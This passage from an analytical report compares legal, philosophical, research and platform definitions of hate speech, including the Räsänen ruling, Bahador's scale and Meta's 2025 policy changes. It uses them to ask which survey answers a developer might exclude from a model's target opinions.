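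American law was once less permissive. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, the conviction of a white supremacist whose leaflet accused Black people of rape and robbery. The court has never formally overruled that decision, but its later judgments have left it with little authority. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave perhaps the best-known defense of the modern position. The University of Turku's *Beyond Räsänen* summarizes his argument that a government that bans an offensive opinion denies its citizens the responsibility of judging it for themselves.

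### What the United Nations asks of states

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that most countries have joined. Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" when it amounts to incitement to "discrimination, hostility or violence". This ban is wider than the American rule, because discrimination and hostility need not involve violence or even lawbreaking. When the United States ratified the treaty in 1992, it rejected any duty under Article 20 to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

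The article is also narrower than many national laws because it covers only national, racial and religious hatred. Its wording does not cover incitement to hostility against women or gay people.

"Hostility" is a vague word that could cover both a cold stare and a riot. In 2012, experts convened in Morocco by the UN human rights office tried to settle how serious speech has to be before courts treat it as a crime. Their Rabat Plan of Action describes hatred as an intense and irrational emotion of "opprobrium, enmity and detestation" and gives courts six factors to consider.

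| Factor | What a court should consider |
|---|---|
| Context | Conditions at the time and place, such as recent violence against the group |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing and influence with the audience |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite, since carelessness and recklessness are not enough |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words were |
| Extent | How public the speech was and how many people it reached |
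| Likelihood | How probable it was that the audience would act against the group, and how soon |

Only one of the six factors is about the words themselves. A pensioner who says "Foreigners are taking our jobs" over dinner is just complaining. The same sentence might be incitement if a party leader shouts it to an angry crowd outside a refugee hostel, though a prosecutor would still need to prove intent.

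The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech (2019) uses the term "hate speech" much more broadly. Its definition covers any communication that attacks people, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. The UN's guidance on the strategy then sorts such speech into three levels:

- At the top is incitement to genocide and to discrimination, hostility or violence, which states must prohibit.
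- In the middle is speech that states may restrict, provided that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as protecting other people's rights.
- At the bottom is speech that may be offensive, shocking or disturbing but that states should leave lawful. The UN wants governments and others to answer it with argument and education.

So a statement can be hate speech in the UN's vocabulary and still be legal. People who argue about whether an opinion "is hate speech" often misunderstand each other because one side uses the term for the whole range and the other only for the part that is a crime.

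### How Canada separates hatred from dislike

Canadian courts have probably worked hardest at defining hatred. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law that prosecutors had used to charge an Alberta schoolteacher for teaching his pupils that Jews were evil. The majority upheld it partly because they read "hatred" narrowly, as an extreme emotion that goes well beyond dislike.

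*Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013) applied a similar definition to a harder case. William Whatcott, a Christian activist, put flyers through people's doors in 2001 and 2002, and four came before the court. Two objected to teaching about homosexuality in public schools and portrayed gay men as a danger to children. The other two, identical to each other, reproduced a page of personal ads with his handwritten comments. People who received the flyers complained under the province's human rights code, which is civil law and carries no prison sentence.

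The code banned publications that expose a group to hatred, and also those that ridicule or belittle its members or affront their dignity. The court unanimously struck out everything except the ban on exposing a group to hatred, and limited "hatred" to extreme feelings of "detestation" and "vilification". A judge must decide whether a reasonable person who knew the context would expect the publication to make others feel that way about the group. It does not matter how repugnant the ideas are or what the author intended.

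By this test, the court found the two flyers about schools unlawful because they presented gay people as predators who would bring children disease and abuse, and called for discrimination. It found the two flyers with the ads offensive, but not hateful enough to be unlawful. Whatcott had to pay $7,500 to two of the people who complained.

Whatcott argued that he was attacking sexual conduct, not gay people, which is the same defense some believers give for rejecting gay neighbors. The court accepted it only in part. Whatcott was free to preach that gay sex is wrong and to campaign against teaching about it in schools. But the court held that the conduct is so closely tied to the group's identity that aiming vilification at the conduct does not make it lawful.

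The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026) added a definition of hatred to the Criminal Code. To count as hatred, an emotion must now be both intense and extreme, and it must have a clear link to "vilification and detestation". Parliament took this wording almost unchanged from the court's judgment in *Keegstra*. The bill received royal assent on 18 June 2026 and its provisions came into force on 18 July, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026).

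The bill the government introduced in September 2025 defined hatred more loosely, as an emotion that involves detestation or vilification and is "stronger than disdain or dislike". The final version sets a higher bar, since an emotion can be stronger than dislike without being extreme. The Act is also more explicit than most laws in separating offensive opinions from hateful ones. It states that nobody promotes hatred "solely because" a statement "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

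The most disputed change was that, since July, people charged with promoting hatred can no longer argue in their defense that they expressed a good-faith opinion on a religious subject or text. In *Canada passes hate crime bill after repeal of religious texts defence*, Colsy (2026) reports that faith leaders have warned that Christians who quote scripture on sexual morality may now face prosecution. The Department of Justice Canada replies that prosecutors must still prove that the speaker willfully promoted hatred.

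The government seems right about ordinary sermons, since calling gay sex a sin falls well short of detestation. The faith leaders have a point about harsher sermons, where a court might find both hatred and sincere belief, and where the old defense could have prevented a conviction. A new clause protects religious and political statements on matters of public interest only if the speaker does not willfully promote hatred, but the offense already required willful promotion.

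### Offense and insult in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In its most quoted sentence on free speech, from *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the court extended protection to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb the State or any sector of the population". Yet it found no violation in that case, in which British courts had fined Richard Handyside for obscenity after he published a schoolbook with frank advice about sex. The judges protected offensive ideas in principle but left each state considerable freedom to decide what its own society needed.

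That freedom matters because many European countries punish insults to groups. EU law requires member states to criminalize public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds of race, religion or origin, and several national laws go further. Sweden bans expressing contempt for a protected group, and Denmark bans insulting or degrading one. In Germany, an insult to a group counts as incitement only if it attacks human dignity and could disturb the public peace.

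The Strasbourg court considered the Swedish law in *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012). Four men had gone into a secondary school and left about a hundred leaflets in or on pupils' lockers. The leaflets called homosexuality a "deviant sexual proclivity", said it was morally destructive to society and blamed it for the spread of AIDS. They did not urge anyone to harm gay people. The Swedish courts gave three of the men suspended sentences and fines, and put the fourth on probation.

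All seven Strasbourg judges agreed that Sweden had not violated the men's freedom of expression. They held that a state may punish people who insult, ridicule or slander a group, even without a call for violence. They also gave weight to the school setting, because the pupils were at an impressionable age and had no chance to refuse the leaflets.

It is unclear how much the result depended on the lockers. The Swedish Supreme Court had acquitted Åke Green less than a year before it convicted the four men. Green was a pastor who had described sexual abnormalities as a cancer on society in a sermon about homosexuality, and the Swedish judges thought the Strasbourg court would probably protect him. But in *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint from a man whom Iceland had fined about €800 for online comments. He had called gay people sexual deviants and lessons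 about them disgusting, and his readers were adults who could have stopped reading.

### The Räsänen case

A later case, from Finland, comes closest to the opinions in social surveys. It concerns Päivi Räsänen, a former interior minister and a doctor who has been a member of parliament since 1995 (Deseret News, 2026). In 2004 she wrote a 23-page booklet for a Lutheran foundation, arguing that homosexual relationships conflict with the Christian view of humanity. The foundation later put it online.

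In June 2019, the Evangelical Lutheran Church of Finland announced that it would support Helsinki Pride. Räsänen, a member of the church, asked on social media how it could treat shame and sin as a matter of pride, and added a photograph of verses from Paul's letter to the Romans. The police opened an investigation. On 4 November, the prosecutor general announced another investigation, into the booklet, and Räsänen responded by sharing it on her own pages.

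Prosecutors charged Räsänen in 2021 under a law on "agitation against a population group". The law applies to anyone who makes public a message that threatens, defames or insults a group because of its members' race, religion, sexual orientation or a similar trait. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. They also charged Juhana Pohjola, the Lutheran bishop responsible for publishing the booklet online. According to ARPA Canada, a Christian advocacy group, the prosecution dropped a further charge over a radio interview after two lower courts had acquitted Räsänen of everything.

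On 26 March 2026, the Supreme Court of Finland convicted Räsänen and Pohjola over the booklet by three votes to two and unanimously acquitted Räsänen over the post.

In the booklet, Räsänen had written that homosexuality was an aberration of psychosexual development and a sexual deviation. In *KKO:2026:27* (2026), the majority of the Supreme Court of Finland found these passages criminal because they insulted gay people as a group, although other passages that the prosecutors had objected to did not. According to Nivala (2026), in *Olosuhdetahallisuus solvaustyylisissä kiihottamisrikoksissa*, a law student's analysis of the judgment, the court found the insult in the outdated medical claims and the ranking of homosexuals below heterosexuals. The punishable passages made social and medical arguments rather than religious ones.

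The majority then had to decide whether punishment was necessary despite the freedoms of speech and religion. They accepted that Räsänen was contributing to a public debate, which normally counts strongly in a speaker's favor. But anyone could read the booklet online, and readers might give her words extra weight because she was a doctor and member of parliament. They concluded that the false claims were likely to maintain and increase negative or even discriminatory attitudes to gay people.

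The judges read Räsänen's words in the post together with the Bible verses and took the whole as criticism of the church's leaders. She had taken "shame" and "sin" from the verses. The court wanted a high threshold for applying criminal law to arguments about what a holy book means and how a church should follow it, and in that context it did not regard the post as an insult to gay people.

The post called people's love lives shameful, which many people would find more hurtful than the booklet's claim that they have a developmental cause. But readers could recognize the post as a religious moral judgment, whereas the booklet gave a doctor's mistaken account of what was wrong with the people it described. The ruling does not make every moral condemnation legally safe, because the court relied heavily on the dispute within the church.

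The penalties were mild. The court fined Räsänen €1,800 and Pohjola €1,100 (Idema, 2026, *Finland's Supreme Court delivers verdict in Päivi Räsänen case*). The foundation had to pay €5,000, and the defendants had to take the unlawful passages offline (Supreme Court of Finland, *Päivi Räsänen and her Internet publisher convicted of agitation*).

### Objections to the ruling

The two dissenting judges and the court official who had prepared the case thought that restricting freedom of speech and religion over the booklet was unnecessary. They would have acquitted on every charge.

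The court convicted Räsänen of making her booklet available online between November 2019 and January 2022, not of printing it in 2004. The present law had been in force for more than eight years when that period began, which weakens her lawyers' complaint that she wrote the booklet before the law existed. Christianity Today's *Finland's Top Court Split on Christian Politician's Hate Speech Charges* (2026) quotes Paul Coleman of ADF International, the Christian legal group that defended her, calling the conviction "an outrageous example of state censorship".

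A better objection is that nothing in the booklet threatened anyone or called for violence. The Finnish writer Katleena Kortesuo made this objection on television the next day, MTV Uutiset reported, and added that people may hold stupid and even offensive opinions without committing a crime. The court gives this some support in its account of the Strasbourg judgments, where it says the central question is whether a statement urges violence, directly or indirectly, or justifies "violence, hate or bigotry". The majority found something milder, a tendency to strengthen negative attitudes, which much ordinary political argument also has.

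The conviction would also have been difficult to reach with the Rabat factors. Räsänen's standing and the open website count against her, but the Rabat experts wanted proof that the speaker meant to incite and a reasonable probability that the audience would act. Finnish law does not require an intention to harm the group or any actual consequence. According to Nivala, it is enough that the writer considered it quite probable that the text was insulting.

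Nivala is more worried about predictability. The court inferred what Räsänen knew partly from her education and her seat in parliament, so the same sentence might be a crime if a doctor wrote it but not if a plumber did. The court also held that Pohjola knew the text was illegal from the time the prosecutor general announced an investigation. But an investigation requires only a suspicion, and a publisher who must treat it as a warning that a text is illegal has to censor the text before any court has read it. In this case, two courts later found the text lawful.

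One argument for the majority's decision is that a false medical claim can do damage that a rude opinion cannot. Readers who would ignore an insult may believe a doctor, and gay people have long suffered from the idea that they are ill. Law and Pluralism's *Finnish Supreme Court, 2026:27, 26 March 2026* also stresses the court's view that people can defend the traditional family without degrading anyone. Still, medical claims can be rebutted in public, as this one has been for decades, and it is not obvious that a fine adds much to the rebuttal.

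Räsänen took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2026, as reported in Kaleva's *Päivi Räsänen on lähettänyt tuomiostaan valituksen Euroopan ihmisoikeustuomioistuimeen* (2026). ADF International's *Finnish Parliamentarian Convicted under "Hate Speech" Law Files Appeal to European Court* (2026) adds that Britain had refused her permission to travel there because of the conviction. The court has not yet ruled.

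The result is hard to predict. The Swedish and Icelandic cases favor Finland, since the language in them was similar and nobody had called for violence. But Räsänen is a politician who was taking part in a public debate, and her readers chose to open a booklet on theology, so her case is quite different from the Swedish one, where leaflets were left in school lockers. If Finland wins, the judgment will allow European states to punish such a text but won't require them to.

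Such cases are uncommon even in Finland. Hannonen and Hyttinen (2023), in *Kiihottaminen kansanryhmää vastaan alioikeuskäytännössä*, studied every lower-court judgment on the offense from 2015 to 2021 and found 106, or about 15 a year, though far more Finns than that must insult a group online each day.

### What the tests have in common

All these tests require someone to express something to other people, and those that deal with hatred or insult also require a target group. The tests differ most in how hostile or dangerous the expression has to be.

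| Test | Hostility or harm required | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | Intended and likely to cause immediate lawbreaking | Not limited to groups |
| Article 20(2) with the Rabat factors | Intended to incite discrimination, hostility or violence, and reasonably likely to | National, racial and religious |
| Canadian Criminal Code | Willfully promotes extreme hatred | Includes sex, sexual orientation, religion and national origin |
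| Finnish agitation law | Threatens, defames or insults | Includes sexual orientation, religion and national origin, but does not name sex |

A developer could fairly easily borrow the list of groups from one of these laws, after deciding what to do about the gaps. The requirements about audience are harder to apply to survey answers. The Canadian offense of willfully promoting hatred excludes private conversation, and the Finnish offense excludes messages among a few acquaintances, so a respondent who answers an interviewer in confidence commits neither offense, whatever the answer is. Courts also often decide cases on the speaker's standing, the speaker's purpose or the state of the crowd, and a developer can't learn any of these from a survey option.

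The legal threshold for hostility determines when speech can be punished. Judges set it high because a mistake can send someone to prison and frighten many others into silence. A developer who excludes an answer from a target distribution punishes nobody, so the same caution is not necessarily needed. A bank clerk who told customers that women make poor leaders would break no criminal law in most countries, but the bank would have good reason to object. The UN's lowest level consists entirely of lawful speech, and a developer cannot decide which lawful opinions a model should voice from legality alone.

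Laws can also restrict tolerant opinions. Since 2022, Russia has banned "propaganda" for what it calls non-traditional sexual relations, whether directed at adults or children. A developer who removed only what Russian law forbids would have little reason to remove the hostile answer about gay neighbors, and might instead have to remove statements in favor of gay relationships.

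## Which statements fall under definitions based on dehumanization or attacks on a group?

Nearly all of these definitions cover comparing people to animals or disease, and almost none cover mild disagreement with a group. They differ most on statements between these extremes, such as a claim that one sex is better than the other or a call to keep a group out of certain jobs. Most of the five test answers also fall between these extremes. Only the one about wife-beating concerns violence, and none explicitly dehumanizes anyone.

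These definitions depend mainly on what a speaker says about a group. Unlike the strictest legal tests, they do not require incitement, so a statement can meet them even if no audience was about to act on it.

### A scale from disagreement to death

Babak Bahador, a communication researcher at George Washington University, thinks it is a mistake to treat hate speech as a yes-or-no matter. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, he proposed a six-point scale of intensity. The version below follows his chapter in *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research* (Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues, 2023).

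| Level | What the speaker does | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disagreement | Says the group's ideas are wrong, or wants to change its mind | False, incorrect, persuade |
| 2. Negative actions | Accuses the group of nonviolent wrongs, or proposes a nonviolent response | Stole, threatened, alienate |
| 3. Negative character | Insults the group | Stupid, fake, crazy |
| 4. Demonizing and dehumanizing | Describes the group as less than human, or as a monstrous danger | Rat, monkey, demon, cancer |
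| 5. Violence | Accuses the group of physical harm, or calls for harm to it | Punched, raped, starved |
| 6. Death | Accuses the group of killing, or calls for its members to die | Killed, annihilate, destroy |

Bahador calls levels 1 to 3 "early warning". Media Peace Project's *The Model*, which describes the scale for use in monitoring, says language at these levels is "typically not considered hate speech".

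Four of the test answers seem to fall in the early-warning range. Putting men or nationals first for jobs is level 2 because it is a nonviolent action against a group, and refusing gay neighbors is probably level 2 as well. The answer about political leaders is level 3 at most, since it implies that women are less competent. The answer that wife-beating can be justified is harder to place, because level 5 covers calls for violence and this answer permits violence without calling for it. It is still much closer to level 5 than to any lower level.

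The scale is less helpful for comparing statements within a level. Level 2 covers voting a group out of office and would also have to cover keeping it out of work, although most people would see a large moral difference between the two. Accusations are also a problem. A historian who says, even truthfully, that members of a group killed civilians scores 6, while someone who calls the whole group stupid scores 3.

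### Does disagreement belong on the same scale as violence?

Bahador starts so low because governments and charities need time to respond to rising hatred. By the time politicians are calling a minority cockroaches, as happened to the Tutsi in Rwanda before and during the 1994 genocide, peaceful measures may come too late. He also thinks that disagreeing with a whole group involves some distortion, because its members rarely all believe the same thing, but he doesn't regard disagreement as hateful. In the chapter that Strippel and colleagues published, he colors it green, as on a traffic light, and accepts that it is arguably "essential to democracy".

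One test of the scale is whether each level contains more of what the level below it contains. Emory Bogardus's social distance scale passes this test fairly well. Levels 2 to 6 of Bahador's scale pass it roughly, because they all involve some hostility to the group, but level 1, disagreement, need not involve any. An atheist can think that Catholics are wrong about nearly everything and still defend their right to worship. And a racist who wants an ethnic group dead need not disagree with its ideas, because an ethnic group doesn't have a shared set of ideas to disagree with.

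Disagreement is also a poor predictor. Suppose that 1,000 disputes between groups begin with disagreement and five end in violence. A monitor who raises the alarm at level 1, disagreement, will catch all five but be wrong 995 times. In Bahador's early trial on leading US media personalities, the severe levels, 4 to 6, made up less than 5% of cases, while levels 2 and 3 made up the vast majority. To learn whether mild language leads to severe language, researchers would need to follow the same speakers or target groups over time.

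Psychology offers some indirect evidence about the middle of the scale. *Hate* (2021) asked 1,074 American adults to describe people and groups they hated, disliked, or felt anger, contempt or disgust towards. Hatred of a group was more intense than dislike and came with a stronger inclination to attack. This difference in what people want to do is a reason not to treat "I don't like them" as a mild form of hate speech. However, the study measured feelings rather than statements, and disagreeing with a group is milder still than disliking it.

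Bahador's scale is a reasonable watch list, but excluding every answer from level 1 up would be a bad rule. Level 1 includes disagreement, and a model that could never disagree with a religion or a political movement would be useless for discussing either.

### Attacks on people's standing

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech harms people by attacking their dignity, by which he means their status as equal members of society. He also calls this their "basic social standing" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*). In a decent society, people can go to work, shop and send their children to school without wondering whether others accept their right to be there. A flyer saying "Muslims Out!" weakens that assurance, and many such flyers weaken it more, a process Waldron compares to a slow-acting poison.

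Waldron wants the law to protect people from this kind of harm, not from offense as such. A Muslim who laughs at the flyer is not hurt, but the whole street still learns from it that some residents want Muslims gone. A cartoon mocking a prophet can upset a believer for weeks without suggesting that believers should lose their jobs, their votes or their homes.

The distinction matters for the test answers because a polite sentence can deny people equal standing. "Men should have more right to a job than women" contains no insult, and many women would not be especially hurt to hear it. But it means that women have a weaker claim than men to work, which most adults need. On content alone, it is closer to Waldron's idea of hate speech than a crude joke about women drivers is.

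Definitions based on attacks on a group's standing may cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any speech questioning a group's basic standing would seem to count, which makes it hard to separate hate speech from contentious politics. Debates over who should get citizenship, who may marry and who should receive benefits usually involve someone's standing. Waldron replies that hate speech laws generally leave a lawful way to express roughly the same view in moderate language. For example, a politician can argue for less immigration from Muslim countries without putting up a flyer that attacks Muslims.

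The reply works for laws about posters, but it depends largely on how people say things rather than what they say. The encyclopedia compares "Arabs out of France" with "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which express much the same idea but differ in how abrasive they are. Robert Post, an American legal scholar, would use the prevailing norms of respectful argument to tell them apart, but minorities often have little influence over those norms. Surveys make the problem worse because every respondent picks from the same calm wording. If manner turns a contentious view into hate speech, hardly any survey answer will qualify, and a developer who wants to use Waldron's idea has to apply it to content alone, where the objection is strongest.

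### Is there one thing called hate speech?

In *What Is Hate Speech?*, the philosopher Alexander Brown (2017) recounts that the legal scholar Mari Matsuda coined the term "hate speech" essentially for racist insults, and that people now use it for a great deal that is neither racist nor an insult. He rejects the idea that all the examples involve hatred. Someone can say out of ignorance that all Jews are money lenders, with no strong feeling, and most people would still call it hate speech.

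A longer definition doesn't solve this. A lawyer might list insulting, degrading, defaming, stereotyping and inciting, along with the groups that count, but people will still find examples that ordinary speakers would call hate speech and that the list leaves out. Brown concludes that the term has a family of related meanings, as Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the word "game" does. Chess resembles football in some respects and solitaire in others, but no single feature makes all three of them games.

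Brown and Adriana Sinclair turned this into something closer to a test in *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech*, the opening chapter of a 2023 book. They compare a doubtful statement with clear examples of hate speech, such as likening Jews to rats or denying the Holocaust, in five respects: target, style, message, act and effect. The statement counts as hate speech if the resemblance is strong enough overall in at least four of the five.

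Not wanting homosexuals as neighbors resembles the clear examples in its target and partly in its message of avoidance, but its style is bland. The act depends on whether the speaker is admitting a preference or telling a gay couple to leave, and the effect depends on who hears it. The statement would probably fail the test as a survey answer but could pass it as a note put through someone's door. Brown and Sinclair place a similar statement, "homosexuality is disgusting", in a gray area. Read literally, it attacks a characteristic rather than the people who have it, but most listeners will infer that the speaker finds gay people disgusting.

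In *A Critique of Brown's Concept of Hate Speech*, Kuna (2020) accepts much of this analysis for everyday language but objects to its possible effect on the law. Kuna argues that legislators should define hate speech as unambiguously as they can, because citizens need to know in advance what is a crime. Brown and Sinclair can reply that they separate the everyday concept from the legal one. Legislators have written precise fraud laws, for example, even though people often use the word "fraud" loosely.

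That is a good reply, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the developer has to either keep or exclude each answer, just as a court has to rule one way or the other. Brown's view explains why more searching won't turn up the correct definition. The developer has to choose which resemblances matter for this purpose and defend that choice.

### What psychologists mean by dehumanization

Dehumanization is easy to recognize when someone compares people to rats, which makes it look like a firmer basis for a rule, but psychologists use the term more widely. In *Dehumanization* (2006), an influential review, Nick Haslam distinguished two forms. In one, people deny others the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement and reason, and see them as brutish or childlike. In the other, they deny others warmth, feeling and individuality, and see them as something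 like machines.

Nour Kteily and colleagues measured blatant dehumanization in *The Ascent of Man* (2015). They showed participants the familiar drawing of an ape-like ancestor gradually becoming a modern human and asked them to place various groups on it with a slider from 0 to 100. On average, American participants placed Muslims and Arabs noticeably lower than Americans. Participants who placed a group lower tended to support treating it more harshly, even after the researchers controlled for dislike of the group. Dehumanizing a group therefore seems to involve more than strongly disliking it.

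"Men make better political leaders than women do" ranks two groups by how well they do a job. Agreeing with it doesn't imply that women are less than human, just as agreeing that "women make better nurses" doesn't imply that men are. A respondent could agree and still rate both sexes as fully human, at 100 on Kteily's slider. The ranking may be false, unfair and harmful to women who want to run for office, but that doesn't make it dehumanizing.

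The respondent's reasons could still be dehumanizing. Someone who thinks women are ruled by emotion and incapable of mature judgment is denying them some of the qualities on Haslam's list. But that person would give the same survey answer as someone who thinks voters and foreign governments take men more seriously, which doesn't deny women any of those qualities.

In *Down Girl* (2018), the philosopher Kate Manne argues that men who are hostile to women usually see them as fully human and expect human services from them, such as care, admiration and loyalty. These men get angry when women withhold these services or compete for what the men regard as theirs. If Manne is right, an exclusion rule based on dehumanization will tend to miss sexism in particular. It would keep all three test answers about women, including the one that justifies beating them.

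Researchers can avoid this by widening the definition, but then it loses its original appeal. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) counted a passage as dehumanizing if it contained any of five things: a negative evaluation of a target group, denial of agency, moral disgust, an animal metaphor or objectification. Two annotators read 918 passages from film subtitles and political forums, and both found dehumanization in 55. Animal metaphors accounted for about 23 of these and negative evaluations for 16.

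The annotators' guide to negative evaluation included a sample sentence about hating a religious group and finding nothing worse than being close to one. This is an angrier version of the neighbor answer. Under such a definition, both rejecting gay neighbors and the answer about leaders could count as dehumanizing. The term "dehumanizing" would then cover nearly every demeaning evaluation of a group and would no longer distinguish an especially dangerous kind of speech.

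### How researchers label hateful comments

Computer scientists have to turn definitions like these into instructions for people who label comments. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Thomas Davidson and colleagues tried to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or that the speaker intends to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms, and at least three people labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. They told the labelers to consider context, because an offensive word alone does not make a tweet hate speech.

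Labelers classified only about 5% of the tweets as hate speech and about three quarters as offensive. They tended to treat racist and homophobic tweets as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. The definition does not make this distinction, so it must have come from the labelers. A developer who relied on labels like these would probably remove hostility to gay people more readily than equally strong hostility to women.

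Bertie Vidgen and colleagues used a broader definition in *Learning from the Worst* (2021), a dataset of about 40,000 short texts, many of which the annotators wrote themselves. It treats hate as abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and divides it into five types:

- derogation, which openly attacks, demeans or insults a group;
- animosity, which is abusive in an implicit or subtle way;
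- threatening language, which includes support for harming a group;
- support for hateful entities, such as glorifying or justifying hateful acts or organizations;
- dehumanization, such as calling people leeches or germs.

Davidson and colleagues would probably have excluded much of the animosity type from hate speech. Survey answers are also most likely to fall under this type. "Men make better political leaders" might count as animosity or as mild derogation, depending on how demeaning the annotator found it. The wife-beating answer fits this classification better than Bahador's scale, because the threatening type covers support for harm as well as calls for it. But a person who thinks a beating is justified in some extreme case arguably does not support harming women as a group.

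Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Pratik Sachdeva and colleagues describe in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022). It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, rated by 11,143 American online workers. Raters answered ten questions about each comment instead of giving it a single label. Nine of the questions cover topics that run roughly from mild to severe: sentiment, disrespect, insult, attack, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanization, violence and genocide. The tenth is whether the comment is hate speech.

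A statistical method called Rasch measurement combines the answers into one continuous score. In a simplified version with yes-or-no questions, if p is the probability that a rater says yes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ − α

where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how severe the question is and α is how reluctant the rater is to say yes. Take an invented comment with θ = 1. A typical rater, with α = 0, would call it disrespectful (δ = −1) 88% of the time and would say that it supports genocide (δ = 3) 12% of the time. For a more reluctant rater, with α = 1, the figures fall to 73% and 5%. The analysis works backwards from all the ratings to estimate the three numbers, so a comment does not score as more hateful just because it happened to reach sensitive raters.

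On the finished scale, scores above about 0.5 correspond roughly to hate speech and scores below −1 to speech that supports or defends a group. The opposite of genocide on this scale is support, which makes more sense than Bahador's choice of disagreement. Researchers can also use the scale to place a comment between the extremes without first deciding where hate speech begins.

The corpus has separate questions for inferior status and dehumanization, which is the right way to treat the answer about political leaders. A rater could say that it ranks women below men and answer no to every more severe question. However, the method assumes that all the questions measure a single quantity, so that a comment strong enough to assert inferiority will usually be insulting and disrespectful too. This is a fair assumption about angry YouTube comments, but survey answers often rank people without insulting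 them, so their scores would probably be middling and rather unreliable.

### How Meta moved its line

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to billions of posts on Facebook and Instagram, covers "direct attacks against people", as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Meta has used this basic definition for years. In January 2025, it kept the definition but renamed the policy from "Hate Speech" and changed much of what counts as an attack.

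| Statement | Published rules before January 2025 | Text in force in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a group to rats or cockroaches | Barred | Barred |
| "No X allowed!" | Barred | Barred |
| Calling women household objects | Barred | No specific ban |
| "I believe that males are superior to females" | Barred | No specific ban |
| "I don't like" a group | Barred | No specific ban |
| Calling gay people mentally ill | Barred | Allowed |
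| Arguing that women should not be soldiers, police officers or teachers | Barred | Allowed |

Meta also allows people to argue on religious grounds for keeping gay people out of those three kinds of jobs. Its allowance for claims of mental illness or abnormality now covers much the same kind of statement that led Finland's Supreme Court to convict Päivi Räsänen, but users in the European Union can still ask the company to remove posts that break national law.

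Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* reports two main reasons Meta gave for its new policies. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, said immigration and gender are subjects of constant political debate, and people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said complex moderation systems make mistakes, and wrongly removing even 1% of posts would affect millions of people.

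Zuckerberg's argument for simpler rules supports dropping the ban on "I don't like", but it gives less support to the new exceptions, which moderators have to apply to some groups and not others. For example, a user may call gay people mentally ill but may not call Catholics mentally ill. Kaplan's argument explains the exceptions better, but it has the same weakness as a window of reasonableness based on popularity, since a prejudice becomes acceptable once enough politicians voice it.

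Critics emphasized the unequal treatment. Ellery Biddle of Meedan, a nonprofit that works on online information, told Axios that Meta had chosen issues that suit the American right, and that harassment drives its targets to fall silent or leave. Jenni Olson of GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, called the allowance for claims of mental illness a complete break with good practice. Other experts feared violence and pointed to bomb threats that followed online attacks on children's gender clinics. Those attacks singled out particular clinics, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a platform allows general statements of dislike. Biddle's point about silence is more relevant, because Meta defends the changes on grounds of free expression, which should include expression by gay and transgender users.

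The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered the new rules in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). The two posts showed a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and a transgender girl winning a race, and both captions described the person as male. The majority found no direct attack under either version of the policy. A minority thought both posts had broken the old rules by calling for exclusion and denying that transgender people exist. The board also criticized Meta for not showing that it had studied the new rules' effects on human rights before adopting them, and asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, where it still appeared in November 2026.

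The case also showed that Meta's old public rules were stricter than its practice. Its internal guidance already allowed users to call for excluding people from sports based on gender, although the published rules did not say so. A developer who copies a platform's published policy may therefore adopt a standard that the platform never enforced.

Among the test answers, the changes matter most for the one about gay neighbors. The old text covered "aspirational or conditional statements" about exclusion as well as "I don't like", and saying that one would not like to have gay neighbors is roughly that kind of statement. The current text requires a call for exclusion, support for it or an intention to exclude, so a preference alone is probably allowed. The old text also banned saying that one group is better than another, which would have ruled out the answer about political leaders. That answer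 is now probably allowed unless the speaker adds that women are less intelligent, because Meta still bars unsupported comparisons of inherent intellectual capacity.

Meta still bars calls to limit a group's participation in the labor market, except in military, police and teaching jobs. A user can therefore argue that no woman should ever join the police, but might break the rules by arguing that men should come before women for any job when jobs are scarce. Users can argue that nationals should come before immigrants, since Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to animals. Meta deals with calls for violence under a separate policy, so its hateful conduct rules do not clearly cover the view that it is sometimes acceptable for a man to beat his wife.

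## Do people agree on which opinions are hateful and which are only offensive?

People agree fairly well about threats, racial slurs and comparisons with animals. They disagree about moral judgments, such as calling homosexuality a sin, and about opinions on which jobs a group should do. Most of the five test answers are more like these disputed opinions than like threats.

A developer who finds the published definitions too vague might let ordinary people vote instead. That would be simple and look democratic. Whether it would work depends on how much the voters agree and who they are.

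### How Americans sorted 12 statements

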